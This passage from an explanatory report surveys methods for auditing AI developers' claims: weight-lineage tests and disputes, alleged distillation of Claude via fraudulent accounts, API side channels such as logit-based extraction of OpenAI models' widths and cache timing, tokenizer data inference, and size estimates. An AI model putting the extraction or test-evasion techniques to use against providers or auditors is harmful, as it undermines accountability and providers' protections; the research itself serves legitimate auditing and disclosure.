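This will affect negative results more than positive ones. A Blackwell match in a future model will still be good evidence, because a developer hiding its use of Blackwell would have no reason to leave one. A Hopper match, or no match, will be harder to interpret. Suppose 40% of new models start on Blackwell chips. If all of those carry the trace, a model without it almost certainly started on other chips. If developers hide it in half of them, 20% of all models will be hidden Blackwell models and 60% will have started on other chips, so a model without the trace would have a 25% chance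 of having started on Blackwell.

Some developers will keep leaving traces because they have nothing to hide or don't think removing them is worth the trouble. The method could remain a useful check on what those developers say about their hardware. But it works only while companies publish their weights, which DeepSeek and Moonshot do by choice. Outsiders can't apply it to the closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer through an API.

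## Disputes over whether a model was built from another

Instead of starting from random weights, a developer can start from weights that someone else has trained. It can train them further, cut parts out to make a smaller model, or copy a small model's layers into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continue training, which engineers call upcycling. Open licenses often allow this. But a developer that then claims to have trained the model from scratch hides the compute that another company used to train the original weights.

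When a developer builds a model from another model's weights, the two sets of weights have statistical similarities that outsiders can look for if both sets are public. Distillation copies only a model's answers, so it leaves no such similarities, and outsiders need other evidence to detect it.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters, on June 30, 2025. Days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had upcycled the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost, the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Huawei was presenting Pangu as trained on its own Ascend chips. If Alibaba had done the first part of the training, Pangu would be much weaker evidence of what those chips can do.

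HonestAGI's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), compares models by their attention matrices, which relate the words of a text to one another. Each layer has four large attention matrices, called query, key, value and output. The researchers calculated how widely the numbers in each matrix are spread, which gives four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled the curves and measured how closely their shapes correlate between models. A correlation of 1 means that two curves have the same shape, and 0 means that their shapes are unrelated.

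Pangu's curves correlated with Qwen's at 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, though some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. The method also produced closely matching curves for models with a documented common origin, including one that Alibaba itself had upcycled.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on July 5. It said it had developed Pangu in-house and trained it from scratch on Ascend chips, without continuing the training of anyone else's model, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The lab acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had licensed and labeled properly. Using that code does not imply that the lab reused another model's weights.

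The 0.927 correlation is less conclusive than it sounds. Each curve has only one point per layer, and two unrelated models' curves will correlate if the spread of their weights drifts in the same direction. That may be why unrelated pairs already reach 0.7. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recalls that people argued about the 0.927 for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs.

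Later tests of the method gave mixed results. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports that it detected 99.2% of related models on the LeaFBench benchmark, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On another test set, listed in Wizwand's *Model Fingerprinting on Model Fingerprinting Dataset All*, it detected only 75% at the same false-alarm rate. The correlation is therefore evidence of a shared origin, but the test can be wrong.

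HonestAGI added more comparisons in *LLM-Fingerprint*, which survives in a re-upload by sweetsky123. Pangu and Qwen2.5 both add numbers called biases to their attention calculations, as the early Qwen generations did and most open models no longer do. Huawei could have copied that design from a published description, but copying the design makes it harder to explain why the biases follow nearly identical curves in the two models. HonestAGI conceded that one or two such overlaps could be coincidence, and that it could not verify messages from people claiming to be whistleblowers on Huawei's team. The paper nevertheless accuses Huawei of fabricating its technical report and suggests that core staff probably knew, which no comparison of weights can show.

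The original GitHub page soon disappeared, and the dispute was never settled. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Both companies had published their weights, but there was no established tool for checking the claim and nobody was responsible for doing so. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among "models of unclear origin".

### Upstage's Solar and Zhipu's GLM

The next dispute arose in a South Korean government competition to build domestic AI models. The government was supporting five teams and required them to develop their models from scratch. On January 1, 2026, two weeks before the first eliminations, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage, one of the entrants, had broken this rule by deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. His main evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of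 the two models' LayerNorm weights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, responded the next day by showing about 70 people from industry and government training logs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), Digital Today reported. About 2,000 more watched online. Ko apologized on January 3, saying he had published before cross-checking because the model was a matter of national interest.

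Kim argued that because the disputed weights make up only 0.0004% of the model, the other 99.9996% was completely different. That doesn't follow, because Ko hadn't compared the rest. Kim's argument about vocabulary was better. About 80,000 of the 196,000 tokens in Solar's vocabulary are also in GLM's. That is 41% of Solar's vocabulary and 53% of GLM's, which has roughly 150,000 tokens. Kim said related vocabularies usually overlap by more than 70%. But a developer can replace the vocabulary of a borrowed model, so this too was only supporting evidence.

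The logs and checkpoints Upstage provided were the strongest evidence, because they can show a model developing from random numbers. Outsiders could show without the company's help that Ko's argument was wrong, but they needed its cooperation to get direct evidence of how it had trained Solar.

### How a 99% similarity can mean nothing

LayerNorm is a step that keeps the signals inside a model within a steady range. Its weights are multipliers, which usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive during training. Ko compared them by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

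cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Two lists of numbers that are all fairly close to 1 have a cosine similarity near 1, even if their patterns differ. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rises and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) falls, yet their cosine similarity is 2.98 / 3.02, or about 0.99. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them gives the ordinary correlation, which here is −1.

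Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* applied this correction to the company's own claim. It also added two models for comparison: INTELLECT-3, which its developer openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's independently developed Phi-3.5-MoE. The table gives the layer where each pair has the highest cosine similarity.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
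|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Known derivative | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar and Phi | Independent | About 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | Independent | About 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

By Ko's original measure, Solar would have been as much a copy of Phi as of GLM. Comparing mismatched layers would also have exposed the problem. In a real derivative, matching layers should be noticeably more similar than mismatched ones, but the average cosine similarity between Solar and GLM was 0.950 for matching layers and 0.940 for mismatched layers.

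The low correlation removes the reason for suspicion, but Sionic AI acknowledges that it doesn't prove Solar is independent, because it still covers only a tiny part of the model.

### What the program decided about its entrants

On January 15 the government let Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research continue and eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud. NC AI had missed a benchmark threshold. Naver's scores were high enough, but it had used weights from Alibaba's Qwen in its vision encoder, the component that turns images into a form the language model can process.

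In this case, weight similarity had pointed to real reuse, which Naver admitted. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51% between the two encoders. A score that high is much stronger evidence of reuse when it comes from a model's large weight matrices than from LayerNorm, because the matrices contain both positive and negative numbers and unrelated matrices score close to zero. Bin Adil and Aamir, for instance, compared a compressed copy of the open model Mistral-7B with the original and got 0.998. The copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

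Naver had also mentioned the encoder in its technical report, so the dispute was mainly about the rule. The company said it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was minor. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung replied that teams could use open-source components only if they wiped the weights and retrained them on their own data. He said Naver had used the weights as they were, though Digital Today's *government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* describes them as fine-tuned. The ministry promised more detailed guidelines on what counts as "from scratch", perhaps with graded scores.

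Upstage also survived the next round in August, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026). Motif, which had joined after the January eliminations, was eliminated despite high marks for technical independence, because users found its model less useful.

### Better tests of lineage

Researchers have since published much more careful ways to compare weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from independent random values. The tests rely on the units within a layer having no natural order. Swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. The random starting values therefore put the units in an arbitrary order, which ordinary training preserves.

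For each unit in one model, the test finds the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, the 57th unit in a layer usually matches the 57th unit in the same layer of the other model. Between unrelated models, the matches fall in random positions. The test uses these positions to calculate a p-value, the probability that the positions in unrelated models would line up at least this well by chance.

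Researchers tried the test on 21 models with the same design, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values of around 10^-308 or less. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Meta's Llama 2 but had since been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, shares its origin with Llama 2.

The basic test requires two models of the same design, and reordering a model's units can defeat it. A more robust version compares two parts of each layer whose units must stay in matching order. It works across different designs and still detected the relationship when the authors retrained single layers from scratch. Its p-values are not mathematically guaranteed to be valid, but they behaved as valid p-values should on the 141 unrelated pairs.

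Training on the same data doesn't make models look related. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same texts from different random starting values, and compared them at four points with four versions of the test. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unsurprising across that many comparisons. A conventional threshold of 0.05 would have wrongly flagged the two models as related, but related and unrelated pairs score so far apart that a much stricter threshold would avoid this error without missing any related pairs.

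Several later tests have perfect scores too:

| Test | What it needs | Related pairs identified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, robust version | Both models' weights, and running both models | 69 of 69 | 0 of 141 with a strict threshold |
| Zhang and Goldstein | Both models' weights | All in LeaFBench | None in LeaFBench |
| Zeng et al. (2026), in *AWM* | Both models' weights | 60 of 60 | 0 of 90 |
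| Bin Adil and Aamir | 100 to 300 MB sampled from each model's weights | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |

Each test's developers reported these scores themselves, on fairly small samples. A test that raised no false alarms in 107 pairs could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 3%. That rate may be low enough for investigating one suspicious model. But Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts about 2.9 million repositories. Comparing all of them with a single base model would produce about 29,000 false matches even at an error rate of 1%.

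Some well-known methods perform much worse. Sionic AI's second analysis recommended REEF, which compares the internal signals of two models as they process the same texts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, REEF detected 63% of related models on LeaFBench and 30% on the test set that Wizwand lists. REEF relies on a similarity measure called CKA. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows that CKA can reach 0.976 for unrelated models with only 200 texts, the number REEF uses. *FNF* (2026) also found high CKA scores between clearly unrelated models. A statistical correction removes this bias, and Zeng et al. use a corrected version of CKA. Without the correction, someone following Sionic AI's advice could have repeated the Solar mistake, even though REEF is a more sophisticated method.

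Even a correct match doesn't show which model came first, so investigators also need release dates or other records. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related if they only started from the same random seed, and their method can't reconstruct a family tree. Like Bin Adil and Aamir, they acknowledge that a determined developer might disguise a copy well enough to escape detection.

### Closed models

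None of these tests works on a closed model, because the tester needs the model's weights. A company that suspects a rival of copying its model has its own model's weights, and *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) treats this as the usual situation. If the rival's model is available only through an API, the company still has to rely on that model's answers.

A model's answers can be good evidence of copying if they contain something very unusual. In 2024 investigators asked Llama3-V, an open model that can read images, to interpret rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. Its answers were suspiciously similar to those of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, and the comparison helped show that Llama3-V's developers had copied that model. But few models have such a distinctive skill, and outsiders may not know about it when they do.

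A model's ordinary answers are much less informative about whether it was built from another. Zhu and colleagues compared how models predict the next word and found that Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did. Conversely, Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models of different origin give nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions.

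*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) concludes that inferring a model's lineage from its answers alone "remains challenging". *Stemma* (2026) tries to make this more reliable by having models choose from a fixed set of options, so that differences in wording don't matter. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing methods lack rigorous statistical guarantees and proposes a procedure that provides them. No test based on outputs has yet matched the track record of the best tests based on weights.

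Distillation is even harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of the model whose answers it learned from, because its weights started from different random values. Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation invisible to weight analysis. A developer could publish its model in full and pass every test in the table even if it had trained the model on a competitor's answers.

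### Anthropic's account of how Chinese labs used Claude

The company whose model supplied the answers can check its own records. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using its model Claude to train their own. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the developers went through resellers.

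| Developer | Exchanges | What they sought, according to Anthropic | Evidence for who it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, image understanding | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
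| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that fit MiniMax's public product plans |

Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's activity. It says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies, which Anthropic doesn't name, had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

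These details could be strong evidence for someone able to inspect them, but the public can't, because the post gives only totals, descriptions and an approximation of one prompt, without any logs. Anthropic has good reasons to keep the logs private, since publishing them could expose other customers and its detection methods. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with all three developers and uses the episode to argue for export controls. An independent auditor with access to the records could check the account, but other outsiders have to decide how far they trust Anthropic.

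The totals also depend on how Anthropic sorted the traffic. Anthropic says that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. If Anthropic sorted the requests incorrectly, its counts would be wrong, and outsiders could not detect the error.

Even complete logs would show only what Claude was asked and what it answered, not what the developers did with the answers. The case against DeepSeek rests more on the content of the requests than on their number, because 100 engineers who each asked 50 questions a day would reach 150,000 in a month. Requests for Claude to grade answers against a rubric look more like the production of training data. Ordinary use by staff is a much less likely explanation for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges.

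It is also hard to tell how much the developers gained. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the amount DeepSeek reported using to pre-train V3. The benefit could still be large, because fine-tuning can work with as few as 1,000 examples.

Distillation can also be legitimate. Anthropic notes that AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but it objects that these developers broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting on the accusation for Fortune, described it as part of a long-running debate over where to draw the line between fraud and standard industry practice. That debate can't be resolved with logs, though they can help establish who sent the requests.

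### Models that give a rival's name

People often suspect distillation when another company's model identifies itself as Claude or ChatGPT. Such mistakes are common. ZenMux's *Data Explorer* reports 50,700 answers from 48 models that were asked about their identity in ten languages. Of these answers, 84.5% were correct and 8.2% named another company. OpenAI was the company most often named by mistake, and DeepSeek's models were the most likely to name another company.

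Training on a rival's answers could cause a model to identify itself by the rival's name, but so could training on ordinary web pages. Many people have posted chatbot conversations online, and a developer that collects web text will pick up some of them without ever sending a request to a competitor. A model trained on thousands of replies beginning with "As ChatGPT" may repeat that name if its instructions don't give it another.

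If a model gives its own name correctly, that is equally weak evidence that it wasn't trained on a rival's answers. Developers can remove the rival's name from the answers before training on them, or teach the model its own name afterwards.

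## What OpenAI's public interface revealed about its models

Customers of a closed model's API can see the model's answers and the price, and can time the responses. Many companies also publish their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. Researchers have used each of these to learn about closed models. In early 2024, OpenAI's API exposed more information than the company intended, and two groups used it to measure an internal dimension of several OpenAI models.

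### Measuring a model's width

A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width, or hidden dimension. In its last step, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. The scores determine how likely each token is to come next:

scores = W × h

Here h is the internal list and W is a fixed table of weights. If h has 2,048 numbers, every set of 100,000 scores is a mixture of the same 2,048 patterns. Once someone has collected 2,048 complete sets, each new set is a combination of earlier ones. The number of sets collected before this happens is the model's width.

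OpenAI's API showed the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, but it also let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Researchers could combine these two features to reconstruct the complete sets of scores.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried the method on six open models. It was off by at most 1 on five of them. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. The researchers then measured five OpenAI models:

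| Model | Width | Approximate cost of the queries |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers also recovered the whole table W for two models, up to a mathematical transformation, spending $4 on ada and $12 on babbage. They saw no obvious way to recover the layers behind it.

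The measurements needed only a customer's access, but OpenAI had given permission in advance, one of the researchers worked there, and only the company could confirm whether the results were correct. Even without that confirmation, the tests on open models would have been good evidence that the method worked.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, developed a very similar method at the same time. They applied it to another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted responses can only raise the measurement. This guess is weaker than the confirmed results because OpenAI doesn't always choose powers of two (babbage-002 has a width of 1,536) and there is no published, confirmed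 width for gpt-3.5-turbo to check it against.

Width also isn't size. For a model with the proportions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, the number of parameters is roughly

parameters ≈ 13 × layers × width² + 2 × vocabulary × width

By this calculation, a model with a width of 4,096, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has 8 billion parameters, and the same model with 64 layers has 15 billion. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of that width do, but noted that a mixture-of-experts model could have many more in total.

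The same patterns can reveal when a company changes its model. Finlayson and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of a small open model and could tell which checkpoint had produced a given set of scores. If the scores changed but the patterns stayed the same, a customer could infer that the company had changed a hidden prompt or updated only part of the model. If the patterns changed too, the company had probably retrained the final layer.

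### After the APIs changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Most commercial providers now show at most the probability of the token the model produced, and no longer let customers adjust the probabilities of other tokens, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

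Ellis and colleagues show that some measurement is still possible. Their method, NightVision, works out a model's width from single probabilities collected over a huge number of responses. After calibration on models of known size, it then estimates the number of layers from how response times grow with prompt length.

In tests on 32 open models, NightVision's estimates of width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models above 3 billion parameters, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average when the true width was known. When it used its own estimate of the width instead, the average error in total size rose to about 65%.

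Those errors are large for a method this expensive. A typical measurement took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. Carlini and colleagues needed $800 or less for each OpenAI model. The researchers also ran the test models themselves, with no other customers' traffic to disturb the timing, and the largest had 30 billion parameters. It is unclear how well the method would work on a much larger commercial model.

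### What a tokenizer shows about data

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbors that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It then repeats the process, often tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, so it preserves a ranking of what was common in the sample. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, joined a semicolon and a line break, a combination that is rare in prose but ends many lines of code.

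Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this ranking into estimates of the mix of languages and code. They collected their own samples of each category and counted the pairs in them. If a tokenizer merged pair m at some step, then m must have been at least as common in the original mixture as every other pair p:

Σ (share of category × count of m in it) ≥ Σ (share of category × count of p in it)

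Each merge produces many such inequalities, and a computer searches for the shares that violate them least.

To test the method, the researchers trained 100 tokenizers for each setting on mixtures they had chosen. With ten languages, the typical error in a language's share was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with about 12 points for random guesses. Separating kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, was harder, with a typical error of about 1.3 points. Accuracy also fell when the researchers' samples didn't resemble the tokenizers' training data. When they used Wikipedia to analyze tokenizers built from general web text, the typical error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points, which would still be small enough to distinguish a mostly English mixture from a multilingual one.

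They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Estimated mix |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code, 3% non-English text |
| GPT-4o | 39% non-English text, with 68 languages above 0.1% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code, 39% English |

The GPT-2 result matches OpenAI's disclosure that it had filtered that model's data to keep only English. OpenAI had also announced that GPT-4o was more multilingual than its predecessors, but did not give these figures.

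These are estimates of the tokenizer's training data, which can differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first Llama model, while Hayase and colleagues estimated 23% for the tokenizer. They suspect Meta built the tokenizer from a different selection of text. Developers also reuse tokenizers. OpenAI used GPT-3.5's tokenizer for GPT-4, and Meta copied that tokenizer's first 100,000 merges into Llama 3's, so those merges contain no information about Meta's data.

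A tokenizer built from 10 gigabytes of text could look the same as one built from 10 terabytes with the same mix, so it doesn't reveal how many tokens the model trained on. The categories are also too broad to show whether a particular book was in the data. Checking that requires tests on the model itself.

### What response times reveal

Response time is a side channel, a by-product of a system's operation that reveals information about it. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to study caching. Some providers store a model's intermediate work on a prompt, so the model can reuse it and respond sooner when a later prompt begins the same way.

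"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" tested 17 API providers in September and October 2024. It compared response times for prompts that a cache should speed up with times for random prompts, usually with 250 measurements of each. It counted a difference as caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. The study detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI, all customers of at least one model shared a cache, so one customer could, in principle, learn that another had recently sent a particular prompt.

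Gu and colleagues also inferred part of the design of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. They found that it responded faster when a text shared its beginning with an earlier one, even if the endings differed. Such models come in two main designs. In a decoder, each token takes account only of the tokens before it, so the work on the beginning of a text can be reused when the ending changes. In an encoder, every token takes account of all the others, so a new ending makes the earlier work useless. Assuming that text-embedding-3-small is a transformer, the standard type of language model, it must therefore be a decoder, a fact OpenAI had never published.

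The inference is convincing because an encoder couldn't reuse the work in this way. The researchers also ruled out the simpler explanation that OpenAI was returning a stored answer to a similar text, because the output changed when the text's ending changed.

However, the test can miss caching. DeepSeek's API reported using a cache during the audit, but the test found no significant difference in response times. A positive result is therefore much more informative than a negative one.

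### Speed and price as clues to size

A larger model generally takes more computation per token, which should make it slower or more expensive to run. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates the best combinations of speed and cost per token for a given model, allowing for the chips' arithmetic speed, their memory, the network between them and the number of requests they process together. An outsider can do such a calculation in reverse, starting from a provider's speed and price and looking for a model size that would explain them.

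Several model sizes are usually consistent with the same speed and price. A provider can make the same model faster by using newer chips, storing the weights less precisely or serving fewer customers at once. Prices also include a profit margin that outsiders don't know, and a company may sell at a loss to win customers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of size estimates based on speed and price at more than a factor of two.

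Speed also depends mostly on active parameters. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) compares two locally run models with about 30 billion parameters each. One, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, finished a typical set of 500 tasks in about 5 minutes. The other, which uses all of its parameters, took about 29 minutes. The speed comparison excludes commercial APIs because their response times include network delays and time spent queued behind other customers' requests.

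### Estimating size from memory

Li's own method tests how many facts a model has stored, so it doesn't rely on the hardware. A model can compute the answer to an arithmetic problem, but to give the year an obscure museum opened, it must have stored that year in its weights. Picking one year out of about 500 plausible ones takes 9 bits of information, and research Li cites suggests that models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Each such fact would then take a few parameters, so a model that has stored more obscure facts is probably larger.

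Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, later removing 89 ambiguous ones, and calibrated the test on 93 open models from 19 developers. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the rest, half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size and 72% were within a factor of two. The 90% interval extends a factor of about 3.2 above and below the estimate.

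Scores on reasoning tests are a worse guide to a model's size than knowledge of obscure facts, because developers keep getting better reasoning results from models of the same size. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two points a month at a given size, while knowledge of obscure facts showed no clear trend over time.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses famous texts instead, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. Almost every developer's training data includes many copies of these texts, so differences in how well models memorize them should mostly reflect size. Nikolić measured how often models could supply the next word in passages from 37 such texts. He then estimated the sizes of 19 open models that use all of their parameters at once, leaving each model out of the calibration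 for its own estimate. Every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

The method is less precise for mixture-of-experts models, so Nikolić gives only a lower bound on their size. The bounds were correct for all 16 such models tested, but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Nikolić also gives only lower bounds for closed models, because their design is unknown.

| Model | Lower bound from famous texts | Estimate from obscure facts | 90% interval from obscure facts |
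|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.7 to 6.9 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 0.8 trillion | 0.2 to 2.5 trillion |

The two columns of estimates are consistent, because a model with 2.2 trillion parameters satisfies a lower bound of 111 billion, but they leave GPT-4.1's size very uncertain. The order of the models also differs between the columns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores much higher than GPT-5.4 on recall of famous texts but lower on recall of obscure facts. At least one of these differences must come from something other than size, such as the training data or how the company trained the model to respond.

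Refusals are one such cause. Li's estimate falls from about 890 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 240 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the newer model refusing more questions, which lowers its score even when it could have answered correctly. The estimate assumes that scores rise 16 points with each tenfold increase in size, so a model that answers 10 percentage points fewer questions correctly will seem less than a quarter as large.

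Two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, checked an earlier version of Li's work and found that the scoring didn't match its description and that estimates for the leading models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li then dropped the penalty and began reporting intervals. The intervals are probably too narrow for the largest models, because very few of the open models used for calibration have a trillion parameters or more. Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, about three times the size of the largest calibration model.

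### Wrong answers and retraining

Li also used the questions to study how models are related. Two models trained separately may both get an obscure question wrong, but they rarely give the same wrong answer. For pairs of models from different companies, the median rate of identical wrong answers was zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time when both were wrong, which suggests that they have identical or nearly identical weights.

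The rate was 89% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update made in post-training, although there were only nine questions that both models got wrong. The rate was below 10% between successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which is about what Li would expect from separate training runs. But OpenAI could also have changed the older model substantially without training a new one from scratch.

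Matching wrong answers are among the few clues an API gives about how a company trained a model, but the evidence comes from small numbers of questions. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer to 38% of the 21 questions they both missed. Distillation could explain that, and so could a mistake repeated on many websites. Li considers the sample too small to rule out an innocent explanation.

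### From size to training compute

None of these methods gives the number of training tokens, so an outsider who knew that a closed model had exactly 100 billion active parameters could not tell from that alone whether its training compute exceeded the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By the parameter formula, training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and training it on 50 trillion would take 3 × 10^25, which is three times the threshold.

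The best-tested methods don't estimate active parameters either. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's factual knowledge is more closely related to its total parameters than to its active ones, but the formula for training compute requires the active ones. Using DeepSeek-V3's total would overestimate its training compute by a factor of 18. Speed is more closely related to active parameters, but it also depends on the hardware and on how much other customers are using the service.

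Post-training is even harder to observe, because a developer could use ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning without changing the model's width, parameter count or tokenizer.

### What a provider can close off

Outsiders can use these methods only while the company offers the necessary access, and the company can withdraw much of that access without breaking a rule or giving a reason.

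| Evidence | What the provider can do | Cost to the provider or its customers |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Remove them, or stop customers from adjusting them | Less control over outputs, such as blocking unwanted words |
| Tokenizer | Keep it private | Harder for customers to predict their bills |
| Caching | Turn it off, or delay the faster replies | Slower responses, and more computation if it is off |
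| Overall speed | Slow responses down or make them less regular | A worse product |
| Knowledge of facts | Train the model to refuse or forget | A less useful model |

Providers have already partly closed off the first three. OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs, and Anthropic kept Claude 3's tokenizer private, although the tokenizer for earlier versions was public. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported their findings, and OpenAI stopped sharing text-embedding-3-small's cache among all customers. OpenAI's change protects customers' privacy but doesn't necessarily hide the model's design, since a customer's own cache can reveal it.

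Knowledge of facts is the hardest to hide because customers pay for it, but Nikolić does not claim that the method would work against a developer who deliberately suppressed a model's memory of famous texts, which could make the model look smaller than it is. Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can also be made to look larger, as a possible defense. They made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768 without noticeably changing its answers.

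## Tests for whether copyrighted books were in the training data

A tokenizer can reveal roughly how much code or French a company collected, but not whether it used a particular book. To find that out, outsiders have to test how the finished model responds to the book's text. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested OpenAI's models this way on 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, which had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. Most of the text in these books is behind a paywall, so if the models recognized the paywalled text, OpenAI might have trained on copies it had no right to use.

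### A quiz on 34 O'Reilly books

The researchers cut the books into 13,962 paragraphs of about 120 words each. For each paragraph, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write three paraphrases, then asked an OpenAI model which of the four versions came word for word from the book. Because models tend to favor certain positions in a list, they asked about each paragraph 24 times, once for every possible order of the four versions. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

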